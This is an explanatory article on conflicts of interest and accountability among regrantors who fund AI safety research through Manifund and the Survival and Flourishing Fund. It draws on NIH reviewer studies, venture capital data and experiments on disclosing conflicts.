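# Conflicts of interest and accountability among AI safety regrantors

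## How regranting works and who takes part

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to another person, called a regrantor, and lets them decide who receives the money. Each grant they make from it is a regrant. A third party, the platform, holds the money, checks each regrant and pays it out. Donors who worry about AI safety (keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm) have used regranting since 2022. Most of their regrantors work in AI safety themselves, on the theory that they know which researchers are good and which are short of money.

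### From donor to grantee

In October 2023, Joel Becker, a regrantor on the platform Manifund, gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. According to Manifund, Long had ideas ready for experiments and good contacts at the leading AI companies, but was unsure whether he should even ask for the desk and model access he needed. Becker found this preposterous and paid for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs.

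Manifund opened its programme in 2023 with about $2m, of which $1.5m came from one anonymous donor. It described the process in its launch post. The donor gives to the registered US charity behind the platform, decides which regrantors should have how much, and has no further role unless he or she wants to change the budgets. The regrantor looks for projects, usually talks to the person who would carry one out, decides how much to give and publishes an explanation, known as the write-up. (People who need money can also post a project on the site for regrantors to find.) Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in keeping with the charity's mission. If it is, they credit the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws the money. Manifund expected most regrants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation.

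Manifund can veto a grant for any reason, but promises to defer strongly to the regrantor's judgment. So Becker alone decided that five weeks of work on AI consciousness was worth $7,200, and Manifund checked only whether the payment was proper for a charity to make.

The platform handles a lot of administrative work that donors would otherwise have to do. Many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money already set aside for charity. Most of these funds will pay only registered charities, so they can't directly fund an individual, such as a student who needs a plane ticket. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that the platform acts as the charity on the grantee's behalf, gets the grant agreement signed and wires the money. This is part of why regrants often go to individuals and to groups too new to have a legal form.

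### Three programmes

The model came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At its launch in February 2022, the fund had invited 21 regrantors and planned budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars, to be spent within about six months. It did not publish the regrantors' names. It promised to screen their recommendations mainly for downside risk, conflicts of interest and fit with its charitable status, and it usually answered within 72 hours. By April the programme had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100m for them. By mid-June they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31m, of which 60, worth $11m, concerned AI. Manifund later wrote that the programme distributed about $100m. That figure is close to the sum set aside and may not be what regrantors actually spent.

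The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme ended abruptly. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the Fund's staff resigned together on 10 November 2022 as FTX ran out of money. Their open letter said that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. Regrantors depend on their donor's money to keep their commitments, and in this case grantees bore the loss.

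Manifund began the following year on a much smaller scale, with 14 regrantors holding between $50,000 and $400,000 each, and it made every grant public. By June 2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1m in total, or about $15,000 a grant on average. In the 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026, more than half of the 146 grants were for less than $10,000, while ten grants of $50,000 or more accounted for roughly two-fifths of the money. These sums are modest for the field. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60m in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, while Manifund's regrantors gave away $2m.

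Manifund still needed donors when it announced its 2026 round, with a minimum of $2m and a target of $5m. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists 34 people, each of whom would get $50,000 if Manifund raises the minimum. When Manifund published the list, many of them had said yes, but it did not yet know whether many others were interested. It has also invited people with at least $50,000 of their own to join as self-funded regrantors, and hopes that employees of AI companies, some of whom have recently become rich, will pay for part of their own budgets. Regrantors who spend their own money have no outside donor whose purpose they could betray.

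The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs the largest of the programmes still operating. Its money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF's main activity is a periodic funding round called the S-Process, in which several recommenders put values on the applicants and software combines their valuations. A round takes months, so SFF also has regrantors, whom it calls speculators, for applicants who cannot wait. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, lists about 40 speculators with some $20m between them, up from $4m at the start.

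Speculators never handle the money themselves. A speculator's budget is a spreadsheet entry that records how far SFF plans to follow that person's suggestions. When a speculator recommends $50,000 for an applicant, SFF pays it out of Tallinn's donations and treats it as an advance on the next round. If the applicant's valuation in that round is $120,000, Tallinn pays the remaining $70,000. If it is $30,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more. The valuation also raises or lowers the speculator's own budget, under a rule that SFF calls impact futures. Applicants also need a speculation grant to be guaranteed a place in the main round.

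(A newer relative, Lightcone Commons, lets funders follow the recommendations of evaluators, who earn 2% of the money that funders assign to them. The funders keep the final say, so it is not quite regranting.)

### The case for trusting one person

Speed is the easiest part of the case for regranting to check. By 2025, Manifund could get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor's recommendation when it had to. SFF says a speculation grant can come as soon as a week after the request, though it promises no deadline. A delay of a few weeks can determine whether a researcher pursues a project or takes a job offer.

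A regrantor who is someone's colleague or former supervisor may also have known for years whether that person is any good, which a large funder can learn little about from a stranger's application. Regrantors can also approach people who haven't asked for money, as Becker did with Long, who had not worked up the nerve to ask. Manifund advises regrantors to look for "local" grants, those within their own network that the big funders have not heard of, and suggests that they ask friends and colleagues for leads. The Future Fund had given much the same advice.

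The argument about committees concerns how they count votes. At the Long-Term Future Fund, an older funder in the same circles, members score each proposal and the fund pays for those whose average score is high enough. A proposal that one member loves and four find odd will usually fail, but it would go ahead if that one member had their own budget. Manifund thinks that people make more speculative grants when they decide alone and are directly responsible for the quality of the grant. But deciding alone also lets an enthusiast fund a bad proposal that the other four would have stopped. When Manifund launched, a commenter who had sat on the Long-Term Future Fund defended averaging votes and thought that working in a team had led to better grants. Manifund replied that teamwork has drawbacks too, and that for grants below about $20,000 it would lean towards moving fast.

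Another argument for regranting is that there are too few grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and expects the total to pass $1bn soon. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide whose main funder is also the field's largest, warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because of this shortage. A good researcher hired as a full-time grantmaker has to leave research, whereas a regrantor can keep their job and spend perhaps five hours a month on the role. Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because their first few grants go to good bets that are obvious only to them.

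Manifund can point to good outcomes from regranting. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2m and tested an Anthropic model for signs of welfare at the company's request. Neuronpedia, a set of tools for looking inside AI models that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use, got its first funding from a $2,500 regrant. But Manifund chose these examples while asking for donations, and it requests 5% of those donations for its own running costs. Nobody has tested what a committee would have done with the same money.

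In practice, regranting also departs from the theory. One of the largest recipients in the 2025 cycle was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the long-established forum LessWrong and could not reasonably be called a discovery. Four regrantors gave it $135,000. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that it fell outside what he had meant to fund, individuals doing research on scheming, but that he thought it worth supporting. Two others said they gave because the usual funders were reluctant to, which is a fair use of an independent budget but not the one the program advertises.

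### Insiders funding insiders

Most regrantors work in or close to AI safety. Manifund's first ten for 2025 included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour), Becker, by then at METR (which measures what AI systems can do), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Lauren Mangla of the research centre Constellation. Aidan O'Gara was already a professional grantmaker at Longview. Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, was the only one without an employer. Some regrantors in other years came from other fields, such as Marcus Abramovitch, who had managed a hedge fund.

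SFF's speculators look similar. Eighteen have agreed to let SFF publish their names, among them the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and David Krueger. Two more, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, designed the speculation grants system, and Habryka also heads Lightcone Infrastructure.

People also move between the roles of grantee and regrantor. Manifund says that many of its 2025 regrantors, including Hobbhahn, first came to it as grantees. The 2026 wish-list has a category for founders whom earlier regrantors funded early on, such as Rob Long. Manifund counts this as a strength, since successful founders tend to know other promising people. But regrantors may also be asked to fund people who once funded them.

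Geography also limits who takes part, because a regrantor who knows Berkeley well has little to offer a researcher in Nairobi. In 2023, readers complained that Manifund's first group of regrantors would all know the same people. Manifund's staff agreed that the group leaned heavily towards the United States and the San Francisco Bay Area, and asked for candidates from elsewhere.

Anyone who gives to people they know will run into conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a tie or stake that could bend a regrantor's judgment away from the donor's purpose. A regrantor who funds a close friend for excellent reasons still has one. Charities and public bodies usually handle conflicts through disclosure, which means stating the tie to the platform, the donor or the public when making the grant, and recusal, which means standing aside from the decision. Both practices rest on accountability,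 the duty to explain decisions to someone who can reward, correct or remove the person who made them.

All of these suit a committee better than a person acting alone, which is what regranting is meant to allow. Becker learned what Long needed through their acquaintance, and anyone applying a conflict rule would ask about that kind of relationship. It is therefore unclear whether a donor can trust a well-connected regrantor, or how anyone would know, since the research may take years to pay off or may never do so.

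## When a personal tie is a conflict and when it is knowledge

In late 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,200 to a small team around Jesse Hoogland, which later founded the research organisation Timaeus. The team wanted to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, a proposed way of understanding neural networks by studying how structure forms inside them during training. The main funder was Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had mentored Hoogland in a training programme called MATS. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's Jesse Richardson called this "the sweet spot for regranting", because it let donors use what Hubinger knew privately about Hoogland's work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) would normally require a reviewer with the same tie to an applicant to recuse themselves.

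It is reasonable to see a personal tie as a conflict of interest and also as a source of knowledge. Months of working together can make a mentor fond of a student and also give the mentor good evidence about the student's work, and it is hard to keep one without the other.

### Eight kinds of tie

Ties differ in how strongly they might bend a regrantor's judgment and in how much they teach the regrantor about the applicant.

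| Tie | What could bend the judgment | What the regrantor may learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Shares, fees or a loan that the grant makes more valuable | Little about the research |
| Employment | The grant helps the regrantor's own employer, or a possible future one | How the organisation works from the inside |
| Family or romance | Loyalty, and often a shared income | Character, but seldom the quality of the research |
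| Shared housing | Rent, and peace at home | Work habits, roughly |
| Friendship | Loyalty, and the awkwardness of saying no | Reliability, and plans that are not yet public |
| Mentoring | Pride in a student, and some credit for the student's success | How the person reasons and takes criticism |
| Own research agenda | More people and attention for the regrantor's ideas | Whether the method is sound |
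| Standing as a good picker | A reason to choose grants that will look good | Nothing about the applicant |

Financial ties are much easier to judge than mentoring. A regrantor who owns shares in the applicant's company stands to profit and learns little about the research by owning them, so a donor loses almost nothing by ruling such grants out. A mentor sees what a student does when an experiment fails, which no application form will show, but also looks good when the student succeeds.

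The last two ties are easy to overlook because they don't require any relationship. A regrantor who believes in a line of research has a reason to fund a stranger who works on it. All regrantors also have some stake in their past picks turning out well. Ryan Kidd, another funder of the Timaeus team, has acknowledged this about himself.

### Conflict, appearance and acquaintance

A regrantor appears to have a conflict of interest when a reasonable outsider would doubt their impartiality. Actual and apparent conflicts usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A regrantor who is secretly dating an applicant has a conflict that outsiders can't see, while one who shares a rare surname with an applicant may be mistaken for a relative even if the two have never met.

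Mere acquaintance with a grantee is neither a conflict nor knowledge. When Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that brings academics from other fields into AI safety, he wrote that he knew and respected its operations director and that he had no conflicts to declare. That seems right, because in a field this small, a rule that counted respect for a colleague as a conflict would cover nearly every grant.

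The US health department, HHS, has turned these distinctions into a rule for the scientists who review NIH applications. A reviewer has a "real" conflict if the reviewer, a close relative or a "professional associate" could gain any money directly from the application, or more than $10,000 a year from the applicant or the applicant's institution. Any other interest that is likely to bias the review also counts. Professional associates include mentors and students the reviewer has worked with in the past three years. The rule doesn't list friends or housemates, so those ties count as real conflicts only if they are likely to bias the review. If there is only an appearance of conflict, the official who runs the review, rather than the reviewer, decides whether bias is likely.

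By this standard Hubinger had a real conflict. Hoogland had been in the MATS cohort of winter 2022–23, well within the three years, and had an interest in his own proposal. A further clause, published on the US government's document site govinfo, requires reviewers with this sort of conflict to recuse themselves unless the NIH's director makes an exception. These rules don't bind a private charity such as Manifund. The NIH can also spare a reviewer more easily, since about 30 attend a typical meeting.

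Whether Kidd had a conflict of interest was less clear. He co-led MATS but had not been Hoogland's mentor. In the write-up for his $20,000 share of the grant, Kidd said that Hoogland had been a scholar in his programme, and added, "I do not believe that this constitutes a conflict of interest." He gave no reason, but there is a fair case for this view, since the grant would not pay him anything and Hoogland's cohort had finished months before.

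But Kidd treated a similar tie differently in a later write-up, for a grant to Catalyze, an incubator for new AI safety organisations. He disclosed that one of Catalyze's team had been a MATS scholar, and explained that funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve. Hoogland was also an alumnus starting an organisation, so his tie was a conflict in the broad sense, though probably a mild one. Regrantors differ over what they call a conflict. Neel Nanda, in a write-up on Manifund, called it "an obvious conflict of interest" to fund two scholars whose paper he had supervised.

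### Does regranting need ties?

The case for allowing grants like Hubinger's can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Regrantors know things about some projects that other funders do not.
2. They know these things through their relationships.
3. The knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decision.

If all three are true, a rule against funding people one knows well would remove the benefit of regranting.

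The first premise is probably true, although the Timaeus grant is a weaker example of it than it looks. Most of the reasons Richardson gives for liking the project were public. The idea was new, the team had published a detailed plan, and it had already run a summit on the underlying mathematics. According to the team's proposal on Manifund, it had also sent similar requests to two other funders, so Hubinger was not the only grantmaker who had heard of the project. But he also had first-hand experience of Hoogland's work, and Kidd had some too. Kidd had watched Hoogland respond to criticism and engage with other scholars' projects, and he relied on this while admitting that he did not fully understand the research direction. Hoogland says the grant let the team start months earlier than it otherwise would have.

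There is also better evidence that experts can see things that are not on a CV. In *Big names or big ideas*, Danielle Li and Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Projects with better reviewer scores produced better results, even when Li and Agha controlled for the scientist's publications, past grants, institution and career stage.

That finding supports the first premise but weakens the second. The NIH tries to keep reviewers from judging applications by their own colleagues and students, so the reviewers must have learned much of what they knew by reading proposals and understanding the field. Similarly, the case for the other two grants Richardson names as favourites rests mainly on work that anyone could read. One was $37,000 from Joel Becker and Hubinger to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, and the other paid for Gavin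 Leech's annual survey of AI safety research. Becker's contribution to the ChinaTalk grant was to see that the newsletter was short of money because philanthropists are nervous about China, partly for lack of expertise.

The second premise is strongest for people who have not published anything yet, because a mentor's impression may be most of the evidence about them. Manifund has said that it finds Hubinger's grants to his own MATS mentees more exciting than his grant to MATS itself, because the mentees have less money and are less visible.

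The third premise is false as stated, because Hubinger could have written a reference for Hoogland and let another regrantor decide. Kidd did use Hubinger's opinion in this way, citing both his endorsement and his grant as reasons to give. A reference takes time, however, and Hoogland's team had told Kidd that it needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. The reader of a reference also has to guess how much to discount a mentor's praise. These drawbacks should be weighed against the risk of bias, but they are less serious than losing the knowledge altogether.

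The argument therefore supports some tolerance for mentoring and working relationships, mainly when the applicant is unknown and the need is urgent. It does not support grants where the regrantor has money at stake, because they learn little about a project's quality by owning shares in it.

### How much bias is too much

A simple model shows what a donor gains and loses by relying on a friend of the applicant. Suppose that each project has a true value in points, which anyone judging it tries to estimate. Statisticians often measure the quality of such estimates by their mean squared error, the average of the squared misses. It has two parts:

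mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the estimates are too high or too low on average. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average.

A stranger has no reason to favour the applicant but knows little about them, so let the stranger's bias be 0 and the standard deviation 4, which gives a mean squared error of 16. A friend knows more, with a standard deviation of 2, but overrates the project by b points, so the friend's mean squared error is b² + 4. With a bias of 2 points, that is 8, half the stranger's. The friend is the more accurate judge until b reaches about 3.5 points.

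Unfortunately, a more accurate judge can still make worse decisions, because a regrantor has to say yes or no. Suppose that a project deserves money if it is worth at least 10 points, and that errors follow the usual bell curve. The chances of funding a weak project worth 7 points and a good one worth 13 are then as follows:

| Judge | Funds the weak project | Funds the good project |
|---|---|---|
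| Stranger | 23% | 77% |
| Friend with no bias | 7% | 93% |
| Friend with a bias of 2 | 31% | 99% |

The biased friend is twice as accurate as the stranger by the first measure and almost never misses a good project, but funds more weak ones. The better choice for a donor depends on the ratio of weak projects to good ones among the proposals. Suppose each good project funded gains three points and each weak one loses three. The stranger does better overall once weak projects outnumber good ones by more than about 2.7 to 1. If missing a good project is worse than wasting a grant, as people who give in the hope of a few big successes tend to believe, the biased friend remains the better choice at a higher ratio.

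The same formula also implies that if a regrantor overrates all of their friends equally, the bias cancels out when they compare one friend with another. The bias does harm when a friend competes with a stranger, or when keeping the money would be the better choice.

Averaging the estimates of four strangers who judge independently cuts their mean squared error from 16 to 4, the same as for one unbiased friend. Averaging four friends who all have a bias of 2 gives 4 + 1 = 5, because averaging reduces the scatter but not the shared bias. So a panel of strangers is more accurate than a panel of friends here, even though one biased friend is more accurate than one stranger. Richardson counts the support of several regrantors in favour of the Timaeus grant. That support is extra evidence only to the extent that they judged separately, and Kidd had relied partly on Hubinger.

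These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured b for a regrantor. The closest measurements come from medical research and venture capital.

### Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) tried to measure reviewers' knowledge and bias separately. She used 93,558 applications that NIH panels reviewed between 1992 and 2005, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

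Reviewers cite good scientists more often, so applicants with many close reviewers may deserve more money. To account for this, Li used the difference between permanent panel members, who do most of the work and have more influence, and temporary ones. She compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. She also needed a measure of quality that worked for rejected applications, so she looked at papers each applicant had published on the same topic as the application within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She then counted how often other scientists later cited those papers.

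Li found that reviewers close to an applicant were both biased and better informed. Each additional permanent panel member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. About 0.5 points of this was bias, which helped applicants regardless of the quality of their work, and by as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would have. But panels were also over 50% more responsive to quality when a permanent member was close to the applicant, so some weak applicants did worse when a reviewer knew their area.

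Li then estimated what would have happened if the panels had treated close applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer publications and citations. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li wrote that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

Li measured something close to a stake in one's own research agenda, and her results suggest that a donor should usually let regrantors fund work in their own area. Her results can't settle the case of Hubinger and Hoogland, because the NIH's rules already excluded co-authors, advisers, advisees and colleagues. If anything, her study shows that experts can still be useful under a strict rule on personal ties.

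A regrantor also lacks the check that a panel provides. In the theoretical model behind Li's study, a committee follows a biased reviewer's advice while the bias is small but ignores it completely once the bias passes a certain point. Manifund's staff defer strongly to regrantors, and nobody there is responsible for disregarding a regrantor who is too biased.

Closeness does not always make reviewers kinder. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals nearer to their own field. A regrantor may be harsher on an applicant in their own field because they know what is wrong with the applicant's method, or because they see the applicant as a rival.

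In Li's data, panels differed greatly in how well they picked applications, and in the worst quarter to third of panels, better applications were less likely to get money. These differences were much larger than the effect of ties, so a donor may gain more by choosing the right regrantors than by policing their intellectual sympathies.

Citation counts also leave out people who never apply. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warned that a student from a minority or a rural institution might look at a "clubby" field and decide not to enter it. She told Jessica Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect bias may also put less effort into their work and applications. Regranting is more exposed to this problem than NIH funding, because regrantors are supposed to look for grantees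 among people they know.

### Friends in venture capital

Evidence about more personal ties comes from venture capital, where investors often fund young companies in pairs or groups. For *The Cost of Friendship*, Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2012) collected the backgrounds of 3,510 venture capitalists who invested in 11,895 companies between 1975 and 2003. They counted an investment as a success if the company later sold shares to the public.

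Investors with similar backgrounds tended to work together, but their joint investments did worse. In relative terms, the chance of success was 18% lower if the two had once worked for the same employer, 22% lower if they had gone to the same college as undergraduates and 25% lower if they belonged to the same ethnic minority. Shared ability had the opposite effect. One investor with a degree from a top university raised the chance of success by 9%, and a second raised it by a further 11%. In the published version, Gompers and colleagues reported that the harm from shared backgrounds was greatest in early-stage investments, which most resemble regrants.

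These effects are large, but they concern ties between two investors, not between an investor and a founder, so the closest parallel is the tie between Hubinger and Kidd rather than the one between Hubinger and Hoogland. A shared college is also only a rough sign of friendship. Gompers and colleagues found that similar investors chose only slightly worse companies. Most of the damage seemed to come from poor decisions after investing, when venture capitalists typically sit on the company's board. A regrantor who recommends a grant and then returns to their own research makes few such decisions, but one who stays on as a mentor or adviser may make many.

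Other studies suggest that some familiarity between investors is useful. *The effects of prior co‐investments on the performance of venture capitalist syndicates* covers 4,550 American ventures that received joint investments between 1980 and 2017. As the number of earlier deals a venture's investors had done together increased, its chance of success first rose and then fell. Buchner, Helbing and colleagues (2023) likewise found that joint investments improved results, but repeated ones with the same partners made results worse. If regrantors are similar, a donor need not worry much when two of them back the same project once or twice, but should look more closely at a pair who keep following each other's grants.

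## What regrantors disclose and what disclosure achieves

Anyone can check whether two Manifund regrantors have funded the same projects. Lauren Mangla's page lists four grants totaling $100,000, of which $80,000 went to two projects that Thomas Larsen also funded. Mangla and Larsen now both work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The overlap is not evidence of bias, since colleagues who know the same field may agree about it. But donors can ask them about the overlap only because Manifund publishes the figures.

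### What Manifund makes public

For every grant, Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the project description, the amount and the write-up. It wants outsiders to be able to comment, and regrantors to answer for their decisions and build a track record. When it announced its 2025 round, Manifund added that a public endorsement helps grantees raise money and hire people, and that no other AI safety funder gives as much detail about each grant. In November 2026, Neel Nanda's page listed each of his donations, including several of $50, and the $69,225 he had left to give.

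The write-up form has four headings. The first three cover the main points in favour of the grant, the regrantor's main reservations and their reasons for the amount. The fourth, "Conflicts of interest", is for disclosing "any romantic, professional, financial, housemate, or familial relationships" with the recipient.

This covers most of the ties a donor would worry about, and mentoring presumably counts as a professional tie. Friendship isn't on the form's list, though the list only gives examples. The list also leaves out a regrantor's stake in their own research agenda or in their reputation for picking good grants.

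The question is only about the regrantor, but regrantors also rely on other people's opinions. Evan Hubinger wrote on Manifund that he backed an independent researcher partly because someone he trusted had recommended the grant. Larsen asked several people he trusts before putting $30,000 into a speculative theory project. Neither named these people, so readers can't tell whether they were friends of the recipients.

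The form also doesn't cover refusals. A regrantor who turns down a project because they dislike the applicant has no write-up to fill in. A form for refusals might not reveal much anyway, because people are less willing to admit disliking a colleague than liking one, as Effron and Raj (2021) argue in *Disclosing interpersonal conflicts of interest*.

### How regrantors answer the question

In 2024, Nanda gave $4,000 to McGrath's project, *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*. McGrath had asked for $10,000 to pay for computing. Sparse autoencoders break up the activity inside a language model into pieces that people can interpret. Nanda wrote that he and McGrath had overlapped at DeepMind but had never worked together directly. He was more concerned about his tie to McGrath's collaborator, Joseph Bloom, who had been Nanda's student at MATS and was still in its extension phase. He thought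 this tie mattered less because McGrath was doing most of the work. He also expected his students and his team at Google DeepMind to benefit from the results, but only in the way that everyone in the field would. In a separate comment, he said he had encouraged McGrath to apply.

This disclosure is useful because Nanda ranks the ties and explains why the main one may not matter much. A reader who disagrees knows what to ask, such as how much of the work Bloom would do.

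Larsen and Mangla had a different sort of tie to Lightcone Infrastructure, which had worked on *AI 2027* as a contractor for their employer and was still working with it on new projects. Larsen gave Lightcone $10,000 and Mangla gave $50,000, together $60,000 of the $135,000 it received from regrantors in the 2025 cycle. Both disclosed the relationship and said that the grant was not a payment for services.

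Mangla went further, writing that working with Lightcone had "obviously" made her think more positively of it and that this had probably influenced her decision. She still gave the $50,000, and neither she nor her readers can tell how much of her good opinion came from seeing Lightcone's work up close and how much from liking the people. She also hoped the money would let Lightcone do more web development for projects like the AI Futures Project, her employer. Her employer could therefore gain a little from the grant, even though she made it in her own capacity.

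Ryan Kidd's write-up for Catalyze, the incubator for AI safety organisations, has a much longer list of disclosures. He gave $15,000, which he expected to last three months. He disclosed that the team included a former MATS scholar, and that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and would accept no money for the role. He also sat on the board of LISA, a London office he had co-founded, where Catalyze wanted to run its programme. He had no financial stake in LISA but said that he obviously wanted it to succeed. Although his advisory role could have biased his judgement, he also cited it as a point in Catalyze's favour, because he could help an inexperienced team choose applicants.

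Kidd's disclosures can be very thorough. When he funded a weekend course in Australia, he disclosed that he advised the organiser's group without pay and that two earlier Australian conferences had covered his travel. Larsen's statement for AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, is just "No COIs". Even so, it commits him, because anyone who later found a tie could show that he was wrong.

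A blank conflict-of-interest field is harder to interpret. Hubinger appears to have left his empty in the write-up for the independent researcher. Larsen explained at some length why he gave $40,000 to a researcher working on a difficult approach to alignment, but he didn't mention conflicts, so readers can't tell whether he had any.

Of sixteen write-ups by Nanda, Kidd, Larsen, Mangla and Hubinger, seven name a tie, although in one of these, for the Timaeus team, Kidd denies that the tie is a conflict. Five say that there is none, and the other four don't address the question or leave it blank. The sixteen were found through leads about particular regrantors, not by random sampling, and Kidd wrote half of them, so they can't show how often regrantors in general disclose ties.

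Some grants have no visible explanation. Manifund's summary of the eight largest projects in the 2025 cycle shows 25 contributions by regrantors and quotes an explanation for 19 of them. The other six total about $65,000. Most are small, but one is a $30,000 grant from Mangla. A regrantor who publishes no write-up doesn't answer the question about conflicts either.

### What a reader can do with a disclosure

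A reader who learns of a tie can discount the regrantor's praise, ask questions, or decide not to add their own money. Manifund's staff can also veto the grant. In McGrath's case, Manifund's Austin Chen approved the payment after Nanda disclosed his ties. Chen didn't ask about them, but he was surprised that McGrath wasn't requesting a salary.

Disclosures are probably most useful to other funders, who may follow a regrantor's lead. Manifund says Rachel Weinberg and Kidd added money for the Timaeus team on the strength of Hubinger's grant and endorsement. Hoogland told Richardson that other funders could see who was backing the work and why. He was "pretty sure" this had played a significant role in later funding from SFF, which gave $500,000, and from others. A write-up can therefore influence much more money than the regrantor's own budget, and any bias in its praise can spread to those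 other grants.

It is hard to know how much to discount. In the earlier example of a friend who overrates a project by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2, the mean squared error was 8. If a reader subtracts d points from the friend's estimate, the error becomes

mean squared error = (2 − d)² + 4

A reader who subtracts exactly 2 points reduces the error to 4, the same as if the friend had no bias. Subtracting 4 points brings the error back to 8, and subtracting more than that is worse than making no adjustment. So a reader needs to know roughly how large the bias is, and disclosures like Mangla's give only its direction.

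### Experiments on advisers who disclose

Disclosure also risks changing the advice itself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by having students guess the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in full, along with a second one about house prices.

In the first experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played advisers or estimators. The advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away, after reading an adviser's suggestion, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value. A note in bold type under the suggestion disclosed half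 of these conflicts, and the estimators did not know about the rest.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Estimators moved further from the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, and their guesses were less accurate than when the conflict was hidden.

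This experiment was flawed because most people underestimated the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran the second experiment with 261 people and four real houses near the campus. The estimators had more information and kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Advisers with a disclosed conflict had to write it out by hand, so that nobody would miss it.

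| Advisers with a conflict | Coins, hidden | Coins, disclosed | Houses, hidden | Houses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice above the adviser's own private estimate | $3.32 | $7.10 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Gap between the advice and the estimator's guess | $5.17 | $7.64 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Estimator's average earnings per round | $1.59 | $1.25 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In the house-price experiment, estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more than twice as much as those who didn't, but still earned over a third less. Telling everyone the true price after some rounds made no clear difference, although there were too few rounds to rule out that people would eventually learn.

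*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two possible reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less obliged to be careful once they have warned the listener, which psychologists call moral licensing.

Suppose disclosure doubled the friend's bias in the earlier example from 2 points to 4, which is roughly what happened with the coins. A reader would then have to subtract at least 2 points to do as well as someone who had never heard of the tie. A reader who subtracted only 1 point would have a mean squared error of 13, still a little better than the stranger's 16. A friend's opinion can therefore still be useful even when readers correct too little for the disclosed tie.

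### Where disclosure works better

The effect on advisers has held up fairly well. Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict, but she found little or no effect on the listeners' guesses. When she combined her data with the original results, listeners still earned less if the adviser had disclosed.

Other experiments have found benefits. Sah has also shown that disclosure can reduce bias where people expect advisers to put their clients first, and increase it where they expect advisers to look after themselves. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that other researchers found disclosure made advice less biased when advisers could gain a reputation or listeners could punish them.

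Cain and Banker think these more hopeful results are weak evidence about ordinary conflicts, because the experiments made it too easy to catch a liar. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so a listener who later learned that value could tell that an adviser had lied. In another, the experimenters automatically fined any bad adviser whom a listener chose to punish. Outside the laboratory, most biased advisers believe what they say, and nobody can prove that they don't.

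On this point, regranting is closer to the experiments with pessimistic results. A regrantor who overrates a former student's research is probably sincere, and it may take years to learn whether the research was any good. Reputation may not fix this either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers reputations to protect in another coin-jar experiment, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make things worse. They add that disclosure rules may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

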